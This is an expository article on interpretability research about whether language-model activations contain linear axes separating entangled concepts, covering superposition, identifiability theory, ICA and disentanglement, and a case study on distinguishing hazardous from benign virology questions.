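# Whether learned representations contain interpretable axes that separate entangled concepts

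## What it means for a model to hold a concept along an axis

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them example by example to improve the network's outputs. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, then computes a new list from the previous one at each of a series of stages called layers. The list computed at a layer is the input's activation at that layer.

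Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 4,000 fix a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, where lengths and angles obey the same formulas. Many concepts seem to lie along straight directions in such a space, including the gender of a noun, the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a city. It is much less clear whether directions can separate concepts that occur together or share most of their content. The most important case in practice is telling acceptable uses of a piece of knowledge from unacceptable ones, since a model that blurs the two will either assist with harmful requests or turn away legitimate ones.

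### Activations, directions and subspaces

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, a type of network in which each token position has its own activation and each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes this stream as a channel through which the components exchange information. Because layers add to the stream, a result from an early layer can persist through many later ones. A concept may still be easy to find at one layer and hard to find at another, so anyone making a claim about a direction has to specify the layer.

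In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers or polite refusals. Developers sometimes continue pretraining in between, on new text from one field. "Further training" means all training after the main pretraining run.

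A direction, or axis, is a line through activation space, represented by a vector v that has as many entries as the activation and is usually scaled to length 1. Each unit of the network has a native axis, along which only that unit's value changes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that units that stand for a single concept seem rare in large language models, where one unit commonly responds to several unrelated things. The paper also explained why there is no reason to expect units to match concepts in some parts of a network, such as the residual stream. If any invertible linear map is applied to a set of word vectors, and the reverse map to the weights that come next, the network computes exactly what it did before, but every native axis now means something else. In the inner layers of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, by contrast, a nonlinear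 function acts on each unit separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with units.

Some concepts need more than one direction. They occupy a subspace, which is a flat region through the origin, such as a plane, that several directions span. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains of membership such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They found the membership information in subspaces of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions.

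### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions predates today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" were nearly the same vector, so the space seemed to have a gender direction. Doubts about how general such regularities are arose early. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

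The modern version, which *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states with harmfulness among its examples, says that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

h ≈ b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant baseline, each v is the direction of one concept and each α is the strength of that concept in the input at hand. To estimate a strength, subtract the baseline and project what remains onto the direction:

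α̂ = (h − b) · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If h − b is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding 3v to the activation while the model runs, which is called steering, raises the measured strength from 2 to 5, because v has length 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, formalizes the hypothesis by connecting three things people had meant by it: a constant offset between paired words, a measurement by projection, and a way to control the model's behavior.

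Elhage and colleagues explain why training might produce directions by looking at how layers compute. A layer mostly computes weighted sums, so a later layer can pick out a concept that lies along a line in a single step, while a curved arrangement would take several. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) derives the result from the training task. It assumes that hidden concepts generate text, and proves under several conditions that a model which predicts the next token well ends up with activations that are approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text so far. One condition is that the text nearly determines the concepts, though the paper notes that a speaker's intent may leave no trace in the words. The proof also covers only the last layer, which feeds directly into the prediction, whereas experimenters tend to find the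 cleanest directions in the middle of the network, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that every concept a network uses is a direction, and the weak form is that some are. Taken literally, the strong form is false, because researchers have found networks that represent weekdays on a circle and, during addition, numbers on a spiral. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a set of test inputs. The choice of concept can change the result. A network trained on records of the board game Othello represents the board linearly, but in terms of "my piece" and "your piece" rather than black and white. A linear readout told "my piece" from "your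 piece" with 99% accuracy, but black from white with only 62 to 75%.

### Readable, used, unique

"The model contains an axis for X" can mean that an observer can read X from the model's activations, that the model's later computation depends on the axis, or that only this axis fits the evidence. People easily confuse these three claims.

Readability is the easiest to establish. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept and fits a direction to them, either by training a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. If the direction correctly sorts new examples, the concept is readable along that direction, but this doesn't show whether or how the model uses it.

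Testing whether a model uses an axis requires an intervention. Sakata and colleagues scored the same directions for readability and use. For readability, they checked whether a direction assigned an entity to the right parent category. For use, they took prompts such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the France direction, added the Germany direction and checked whether Germany became the more likely continuation. On the tree of living organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 for readability and 0.65 for use, while the larger Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. Qwen3's low score for use shows that a direction can be readable even when editing it gives little control over the model's output. It does not prove that Qwen3 ignores an animal's category, since the model may compute with it somewhere that the edit did not reach.

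*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the same gap by splitting a truthfulness probe into smaller components and removing some of them from the running model. Removing components chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they were active flipped the model's answers in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing components chosen for alignment alone. The components most closely aligned with the probe were therefore not the ones that most affected the model's behaviour.

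Of the three claims, uniqueness gets the least attention, although the other two do not imply it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained ordinary probes, then retrained them using only directions with a large effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially. So one concept at one layer had at least two directions that read it nearly equally well, and one of them steered the model better. Successful steering does not establish uniqueness either. Barez and colleagues warn, with refusal as their example, that a direction that changes a behaviour may be only one of several structures in the model that carry it.

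Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a measuring rule, so they are different kinds of object even when their numbers are identical. Suppose both are (1, 1). Now double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the weights that receive it, so that the model's outputs stay the same. The displacement becomes (2, 1), but the probe must become (½, 1) to keep giving the same readings. The two vectors are now about 37 degrees apart, though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. A claim that two methods found "the same axis" therefore has to specify which changes of coordinates count as harmless. A related question is identifiability, or whether data and assumptions determine the axes at all. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a six-level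 scale of claims to separate recovering a concept's value from identifying the axes, and they stress that the value can be recovered accurately while the directions that generated the activations remain undetermined.

### How concepts become entangled

Two concepts are entangled when intervening on one also affects the other. Entanglement can arise in the data, in the geometry of the activations, or in the computation that uses those activations, and the remedies differ.

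Correlation in the training data is the most familiar source of entanglement. If nurses in a body of text are mostly women, then a vector that runs from male words to female words will pick up some of the difference between doctors and nurses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) repeats a well-known result from word embeddings, in which "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "nurse". The same problem arises when fitting an axis to a sample. If two concepts always appear together in the examples, a direction for either one, or for any mixture of the two, sorts the examples equally well, so accuracy can't be used to tell which of them the method found. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. Separating the concepts requires examples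 in which one appears without the other. For experiments, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) generates text in which the correlation between known concepts is set in advance.

A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. A language model can plausibly use far more than m concepts, and under the superposition hypothesis, it stores them along directions that are not all at right angles.

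The smallest instructive case has three concepts in two dimensions. Draw a circle on paper and three arrows from its centre to the rim, spaced like the spokes of a three-spoked steering wheel, 120 degrees apart. With the first arrow pointing right, their coordinates are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The product of any two different arrows is −½. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the true strengths of the concepts. The activation is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, and projecting it onto the first arrow gives

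w₁ · h = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃.

The first term is the signal and the other two are interference. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A network can recover the correct strengths by applying the ReLU, a very common nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each concept present appears at half its true strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with none of them. Shi and colleagues, who use this example, point out that no decoder can distinguish those two inputs.

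Rearranging the arrows can't remove the overlap when there are more arrows than dimensions. For d arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different arrows, must total at least d(d − m)/m. For three arrows in a plane, that minimum is 1.5. The three-spoked wheel, with arrows 120° apart, reaches it exactly because each of the six ordered pairs contributes ¼.

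Superposition is workable because most concepts are absent from most inputs, so they rarely interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. High-dimensional space has room for far more features than a plane, since the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Still, superposition works least well for concepts that tend to be active at the same time, as concepts within one subject do.

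Superposition is well established in toy networks but remains a hypothesis about large ones. The usual evidence for it, units that respond to several unrelated things, is weaker than it looks because such units can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two concepts at right angles, one per unit, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both units then respond to both concepts, although the concepts' directions are still at right angles.

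The last source of trouble is shared downstream effects, which can arise even when the directions at a layer look perfectly separate. If two directions are at right angles, adding some of the first leaves the projection onto the second unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* concludes that one can change such features independently. At that layer this follows from arithmetic, but the output depends on all the later layers, which can combine the two. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier findings that making steering vectors perpendicular does not remove the interference between behaviours. It also studies the interactions among 67 behaviours in three models and finds that they are asymmetric, so steering one behaviour can shift a second more than steering the second shifts the first. The angle between two vectors is the same in either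 order, so it cannot explain this asymmetry.

Steering also has uneven side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how much steering for one purpose changed other behaviours. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, while social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering refusal affected nearly every behaviour the benchmark covers. Whether two directions are at right angles depends on the choice of coordinates, so some theorists look for a better geometry. *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a dissertation from the University of Chicago, derives one from the model's output probabilities and uses it to shift a target concept while changing everything else as little as possible.

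### Virology questions, benign and hazardous

Dual-use knowledge, which serves legitimate science but could also serve someone who means harm, presents all of these difficulties. The standard example is virology, where the facts behind vaccine development overlap with facts that could help someone create a biological threat. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) write in *Mark, Don't Erase* that hazardous and benign knowledge here share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither a list of forbidden words nor the removal of a whole region of the model's representations will separate them.

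*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a test of how models refuse biological questions, includes requests on the harmless side of the border. One is to explain how undergraduate courses usually teach the entry of viruses into cells. Another, closer to the border, is to explain how the literature on biosafety oversight discusses research that gives pathogens new functions. Requests even closer to the border are to explain how the characteristics of airborne pathogens affect public-health planning, or to write a scene from a pandemic thriller. A university lecturer could say even these last requests aloud, although they are full of alarming words.

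Lee, Han and Yun measured how much hazardous and benign biology questions overlap in activation space. They took questions from a benchmark of hazardous biology and from an ordinary virology exam, ran them through versions of Qwen2.5-14B that they had trained to refuse hazardous questions, and recorded the activation just before the answer, a list of 5,120 numbers. They then projected these points onto the two directions of greatest variation. Of the benign virology questions, 43% fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. A two-dimensional projection can show overlap where the full space has none, so it may hide a direction that separates the two sets. But the sets also come from different sources, so part of any distance between them may reflect the question writers' style rather than hazard.

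A virology topic axis can't separate hazardous questions about viruses from benign ones, even if a filter based on it has high accuracy. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions has 100 hazardous ones about viruses, 100 benign ones about viruses and 800 benign ones about other topics. A filter that flags every question with a high projection on the virology axis catches all the hazardous ones and is right 90% of the time. But it wrongly flags all 100 benign questions about viruses, the only ones where topic and hazard differ.

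An axis for acceptable use has to behave differently, and one can say exactly how. Write h(t, u) for the average activation of requests on topic t that put the knowledge to use u, and let v be the candidate axis, pointing towards hazard. Within each topic that has a hazardous side, the gap

v · [h(t, hazardous) − h(t, benign)]

must be positive and large. Between any two topics t and t′, the gap

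v · [h(t, benign) − h(t′, benign)]

must be close to zero, so that a benign question about viruses scores no higher than a benign question about cookery. A topic axis does the reverse on both counts. Averages are not enough either: individual questions have to fall on the correct side of a single threshold that serves all topics, and the thriller scene has to land among the benign ones despite its vocabulary. If the hazardous gap appears in virology but vanishes in, say, computer security, then the axis marks dangerous virology and not unacceptable use in general, which may still be worth having but is a smaller discovery.

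Checking this requires pairs of examples that share a topic but differ in use. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, assembled 2,583 such pairs across 68 dual-use concepts, including cybersecurity and disinformation, because earlier benchmarks drew their harmful and harmless material from unrelated facts. They built the pairs to test methods that remove harmful behaviour from a model, and they score a model by its helpfulness on the benign example minus its harmfulness on the other. The pairs also suit the search for an axis, but GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and the later GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, with instructions to mirror the structure of the originals. A direction that separates the answers could therefore reflect which model wrote them, since authorship and harmfulness are correlated in this data.

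An axis that sorts harmless questions from hazardous ones would show only that the distinction can be read from the model's representations. If the model also uses the axis, steering towards the hazardous end should make it refuse a harmless virology question, and steering back should make it answer again. Neither change should affect its knowledge of virology. If steering stops the model from answering by making it worse at biology, the axis has not separated the topic from its hazardous use.

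## When data determine the axes and when they do not

Looking for an axis of acceptable use only makes sense if the data determine one, and often they don't. Two quite different sets of axes can fit the same data perfectly, and more data of the same kind won't help to choose between them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always imply different data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a small example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer imitates a coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and printing heads whenever the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20.

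### The rotation problem

Suppose that requests to a language model vary in two independent ways: how much they concern viruses (s₁) and how hazardous they are (s₂). Suppose also that each factor follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The joint density is then

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

This depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is perfectly round. Now turn the axes by an angle θ:

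u₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, u₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Rotating the axes preserves distances, so u₁² + u₂² equals s₁² + s₂². The new coordinates therefore have the same density as the old ones and are also independent standard Gaussians. At 45 degrees, u₁ is (s₁ + s₂)/√2, an equal mix of topic and hazard, and u₂ is (s₂ − s₁)/√2, hazard minus topic. Someone who sees only the unlabelled points has no reason to prefer the true axes to the rotated ones.

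Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Let the observed activations be x = As, where the matrix A mixes the factors. Variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In two dimensions there are three of these values (two variances and one covariance), but A has four entries, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined. In 1,000 dimensions there are 500,500 values for a million unknowns. Users of factor analysis, an older statistical method, have known this for decades as the problem of factor rotation.

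### How independent component analysis escapes it

If the factors are independent, only Gaussian ones can form a round cloud. If each factor is instead −1 or +1 with equal probability, the points sit on the four corners of a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates u₁ and u₂, where u₁ is −√2, 0 or √2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. These coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because u₂ must be 0 whenever u₁ is √2. An observer who knows that the true factors are independent can therefore reject the rotated axes.

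Independent component analysis (ICA) turns this into a method. It assumes that x = As, that A is invertible, and that the factors are independent with at most one of them Gaussian. Mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than their ingredients, so ICA searches for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. One way to measure this is the average fourth power, which is 3 for a standard Gaussian. For the square, along a direction at angle θ, it is

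E[u₁⁴] = 1 + sin² 2θ.

The value is 1 along the true axes and rises to 2 halfway between them, so it is farthest from 3 at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These angles give the two true axes, each in both directions. ICA can't recover the axes' order, sign or scale, but these ambiguities are harmless. The scale is ambiguous because doubling a factor and halving its column in A leaves the data unchanged.

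Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities. They first rescale the data so that the only unknown is a rotation A, then suppose that the rotated coordinates are also independent. The log density of these coordinates is then a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. This means that AᵀDA is diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the factors' log densities. For Gaussian factors, these derivatives are all the same constant, so every rotation satisfies this condition. For other factors, they vary from point to point, so there is a point at which the diagonal entries of D all differ. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to order and sign, so A can only reorder the axes and flip them.

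These assumptions fit neural networks poorly. The basic theorem requires as many observed dimensions as factors, but a network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The independence assumption is a bigger problem here, because hazard and topic are surely correlated in real requests. Standard ICA returns uncorrelated components by construction, so if two true factors are correlated, at least one of the axes it returns must be wrong.

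The mixing must also be linear. In 1952 Georges Darmois showed that if the mixing can be any smooth nonlinear function, independence no longer identifies the factors. For example, suppose we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile has the same distribution at every height, so it is independent of height. But the same construction works starting from height plus weight, or any other blend of the two, and each starting point gives a different pair of independent candidate factors.

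### Disentanglement without labels

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that deep networks would find the true factors of images anyway. A leading attempt was β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image x into a few noisy numbers z, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. β-VAE trains the pair to maximize

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

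The expectation is higher when reconstruction is more accurate. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for one image, q(z|x), departs from a fixed reference p(z), normally a set of independent standard Gaussians. At β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE, and a larger β more heavily penalizes passing information through z.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on pictures of a single blob whose horizontal and vertical position varied. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four units, while the β-VAE, with β = 150, used two. The researchers proposed that the units might line up with the true factors because some factors improve the rebuilt image more than others, so encoding them more precisely is more useful, and the encoder can only adjust its precision unit by unit. In a related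 test on simple shapes, a model with very little capacity encoded only position, then added size, shape and rotation as the capacity limit rose. The proposal does not cover factors that matter equally, and in the same test horizontal and vertical position always took equal shares of the capacity.

A high β also makes the rebuilt images worse. The 2018 paper *Disentangling by Factorising* explains why by splitting the average KL term into the information that z carries about the image and the mismatch between the overall distribution of z and the reference. A penalty meant to reduce the mismatch therefore also penalizes the information. A more basic difficulty, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, is that a VAE's usual reference distribution is a set of independent standard Gaussians, which brings back the rotation problem.

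Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the difficulty is general. Their theorem concerns two or more factors whose joint density is a product of separate densities, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), which means that the factors are independent. For any such factors there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, and yet

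∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j.

So changing any one of the original factors changes every entry of f(z). The same images could have come from z or from f(z), and a representation that disentangles one of them entangles the other. The images alone don't determine which of the two a method has found.

For two Gaussian factors, the 45-degree rotation is such a function. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a percentile and then to the matching Gaussian value, rotate, and convert back. This doesn't contradict the ICA theorem, because the resulting function is nonlinear and the theorem covers only linear mixing.

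The theorem is about arbitrary data, so models could still succeed on particular data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a 2020 follow-up, notes that the proof does not account for structure that real data may have, and that some models may naturally recover the true factors. Such success would depend on an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data.

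Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had a suitable bias. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six settings per method, 50 random seeds per setting and seven image data sets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some runs scored well, but the team found no reliable way to identify them without labels. They also tried choosing the setting on one data set and using it on another. When they used the same disentanglement score on both, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the data set stayed the same. The experiment covered only VAEs trained on toy-like images, whereas the theorem covers every method that relies on unlabelled data alone.

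### Information that restores the axes

Paired examples are the simplest remedy. If the mixing is linear and two inputs differ only in factor 1, by an amount δ, then

x′ − x = δa₁,

where a₁ is the column of A that belongs to factor 1. The difference points straight along the axis, whatever the distribution of the factors and however strongly they are correlated in the original data. Pairs of requests that share a topic and differ in use are valuable for this reason. The catch is that everything else has to stay the same, or at least to vary in ways that average out. Sparse shift autoencoders relax this demand by working with pairs that differ in several unknown concepts at once.

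Data from several environments can help determine the axes even when examples are not matched across environments. Suppose the two Gaussian factors again each have variance 1, and a second source of data is added in which s₁ has variance 4. The data from the second source form an elliptical cloud whose long axis lies along s₁. In that source, coordinates along axes rotated by θ have covariance (1 − 4) sin θ cos θ, which is −1.5 at 45 degrees, while coordinates along the true axes have covariance 0 in both sources. The second source therefore resolves the rotation ambiguity, even though every variable is still Gaussian.

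With curved mixing, the same idea requires more assumptions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs for data divided into known segments, where the factors' distributions belong to a standard family and change enough from one segment to the next. These proofs recover each factor only up to some function of itself, which in the simplest models is its square. In time series, if each factor has enough structure over time, independence between factors at every time lag gives many more constraints than independence at a single moment, which was all that Darmois's construction had to satisfy.

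Interventions change one factor and leave the others alone. An experimenter who moves one object in a scene knows which factor caused the change in the picture. Random interventions also break correlations in the original data. For these reasons, Locatello and colleagues recommended working with interaction, grouped examples and data over time instead of making further attempts to learn from unlabelled still images.

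Another approach is to restrict the model instead of enriching the data. Allowing only linear decoders reduces the problem to ordinary ICA but excludes most deep networks, so it is more useful to ask how much curvature a decoder can have while the data still determine the axes.

### The same axes again, or the right ones

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (March 2026), Nelson, Fumero and colleagues answer this with a theorem about decoders that distort distances only a little. They first separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the model produces it again, and structurally identifiable if it matches the factors that generated the data.

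In symbols, let f and f′ be the encoders of any two perfectly trained copies of a model, and let h be a transformation from some simple class, such as rotations. The representation is statistically identifiable to within ε if there is always an h for which

‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε,

where the bars denote the largest distance over essentially all inputs. It is structurally identifiable to within ε if, for the true factors u, there is always an h for which

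‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

An axis can be statistically identifiable without representing the concept it is named after. With enough data, every straight-line fit to a curved relationship returns the same line, even though the line has the wrong shape. Similarly, ten retrained models might all contain the same "hazard" axis, even though that axis tracks alarming vocabulary rather than hazard.

The main theorem splits a network into an encoder f and everything after it, g. It assumes that training determines the output of the whole network and that g is smooth, never sends two representations to the same output, and changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction:

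‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖ for nearby z and z′.

It also assumes that the representations fill a convex region, one without holes or dents. Any two trained encoders then agree up to a rigid motion (a rotation, a reflection or a shift), with an error of at most

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the diameter of the region and c_D is a constant that depends only on its dimension D. The proof translates one representation into the other by applying the first model's g and then the inverse of the second model's g. Each step distorts distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, so the translation distorts them by at most (1 + L)². Older results in geometry show that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion.

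The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. In three dimensions c_D is about 18.8, so the permitted error exceeds the whole diameter once L passes roughly 0.0014, a distortion of about 0.14 percent. The theorem is useful for its qualitative prediction, which held in a small test. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoders could distort distances. Paired representations agreed better with less distortion, even though the decoders that distorted least reconstructed the digits least accurately.

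Representations that match up to a rigid motion can still differ by a rotation. The final step is therefore to whiten the representation, making its coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, and then use ICA to choose the rotation. A second theorem shows that if ICA converges well, retrained models agree up to the order and sign of their coordinates, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ do not depend on ε. In tests on pretrained models, ICA achieved part of the benefit of the best possible rigid alignment without ever comparing the two models. It achieved 59% of that benefit for the best pair of autoencoders, 40% for two image classifiers, and only 25% for two copies of the small language model Pythia-160M trained with different random seeds.

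Recovering the true factors requires more assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the model must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that generated the data must distort distances only a little. Images of a white square moving across a black background satisfy the last condition, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

On four image datasets with known factors, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised average modularity, the degree to which each unit encodes a single factor, from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. The autoencoder with ICA also captured slightly more of the factors' information than β-VAE (0.83 against 0.81), but it scored lower on compactness, the degree to which each factor occupies a single unit (0.40 against 0.55). On photographs of a real robot arm, another VAE variant had higher modularity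 than the autoencoder with ICA (0.51 against 0.44). These are all best-case scores because the researchers used the labels to select which trained models to report, so the advice of Locatello and colleagues about needing labels still applies.

The more practical test used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder (a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images) trained on microscope pictures of cells. Biologists want to see what switching off a gene does to a cell, but the pictures also vary by plate and experiment. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to tell gene-edited cells from unedited ones and tested them on plates not used in training. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random edited example above a random unedited one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

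| Gene | Original axes | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

The random rotation tests whether the choice of axes matters, because it keeps all the information and changes only the axes. The classifiers are sensitive to this change because they split on one coordinate at a time. ICA outperformed the random rotation for all six genes studied. However, whitening alone accounted for more than half of the improvement for every gene. Because no list of true biological factors exists to check against, the improvement is indirect evidence that the axes separate biology from technical variation.

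### What next-token prediction leaves open

For language models, the identifiability result is exact but weak. In its last step, a next-token predictor turns the text so far, x, into an activation f(x), gives each possible token y a vector g(y), and computes

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. As with word vectors, one can multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix M and every g(y) by the inverse of Mᵀ without changing any prediction.

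Earlier theorems showed that if two models have the same number of dimensions, make identical predictions and meet a diversity condition, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The diversity condition requires the activations, and also the differences between token vectors, to spread over all the available dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement that the models have the same number of dimensions. In its result, the linear map connects only the parts of the two activation spaces that affect the predictions, and the rest may differ in any way.

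If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, a linear map keeps them parallel. If a weighted sum of activations separates English text from other text, some weighted sum still does so after the map. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models that make the same predictions or in none, which may help explain why researchers keep finding them.

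An invertible linear map between two models' representations need not preserve angles. For example, the map that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1) takes two perpendicular directions and leaves them 45 degrees apart. Topic and hazard can therefore be perpendicular in one model and overlap heavily in another that predicts equally well. More generally, an invertible linear map can send any full set of independent directions to any other, so the predictions give no reason to choose "hazard" as an axis over "hazard plus topic". Steering vectors have a similar ambiguity. Within one trained model, labels or an assumption such as sparsity can still pick out an axis, but the choice then depends on those labels or that assumption.

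Real models also don't make identical predictions. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that two models' predictions can be close in KL divergence while their final activations are far apart. In their comparison, the best linear map between the two Pythia models left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the activation space, compared with 4% for the best pair of autoencoders. Their theorem extends the theory to earlier layers, where experimenters usually look for concepts, but only if later layers distort distances very little, which is hard to check in a large model.

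### Native axes in 12 language models

If a model's predictions do not determine its axes, one might expect the individual units of its residual stream to be an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this on 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. For each unit in one model, they found the best-correlated unit in another model on one set of sentences, then scored the match by the correlation on different sentences. They repeated the matching after randomly rotating the second model's axes. Rotation preserves every distance between activations, so if the native axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same.

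Random rotation had a small but consistent effect. It lowered the correlation in every comparison between models. With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 for native axes and 0.25 after rotation, a drop of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). In two experiments that matched units to brain scans of people reading sentences, rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. For linguistic features, including grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is, the average drops ranged from 0.018 to 0.054, and native axes did better in at least nine of the 12 models for each group of features.

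The study also searched for the best-matching rotation, which beat the native axes for every model and target. In an analysis of all voxels in the brain's language areas, random axes scored 0.037 and 0.036 in the two experiments, native axes 0.044 and 0.047, and the best rotation 0.057 and 0.067, so the native axes were about a third of the way from random to best. For the linguistic features, one shared rotation did almost as well as a separate rotation for each task. These models therefore have a coordinate system, different from the one formed by their units, in which single axes follow many linguistic features well.

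De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they score better than random axes but worse than the best rotation. The term means that a unit carries more information about the target than a random direction would, not that it stands for one concept. Most of the features they tested concerned grammar and word meaning, which are fairly different from a distinction such as acceptable use.

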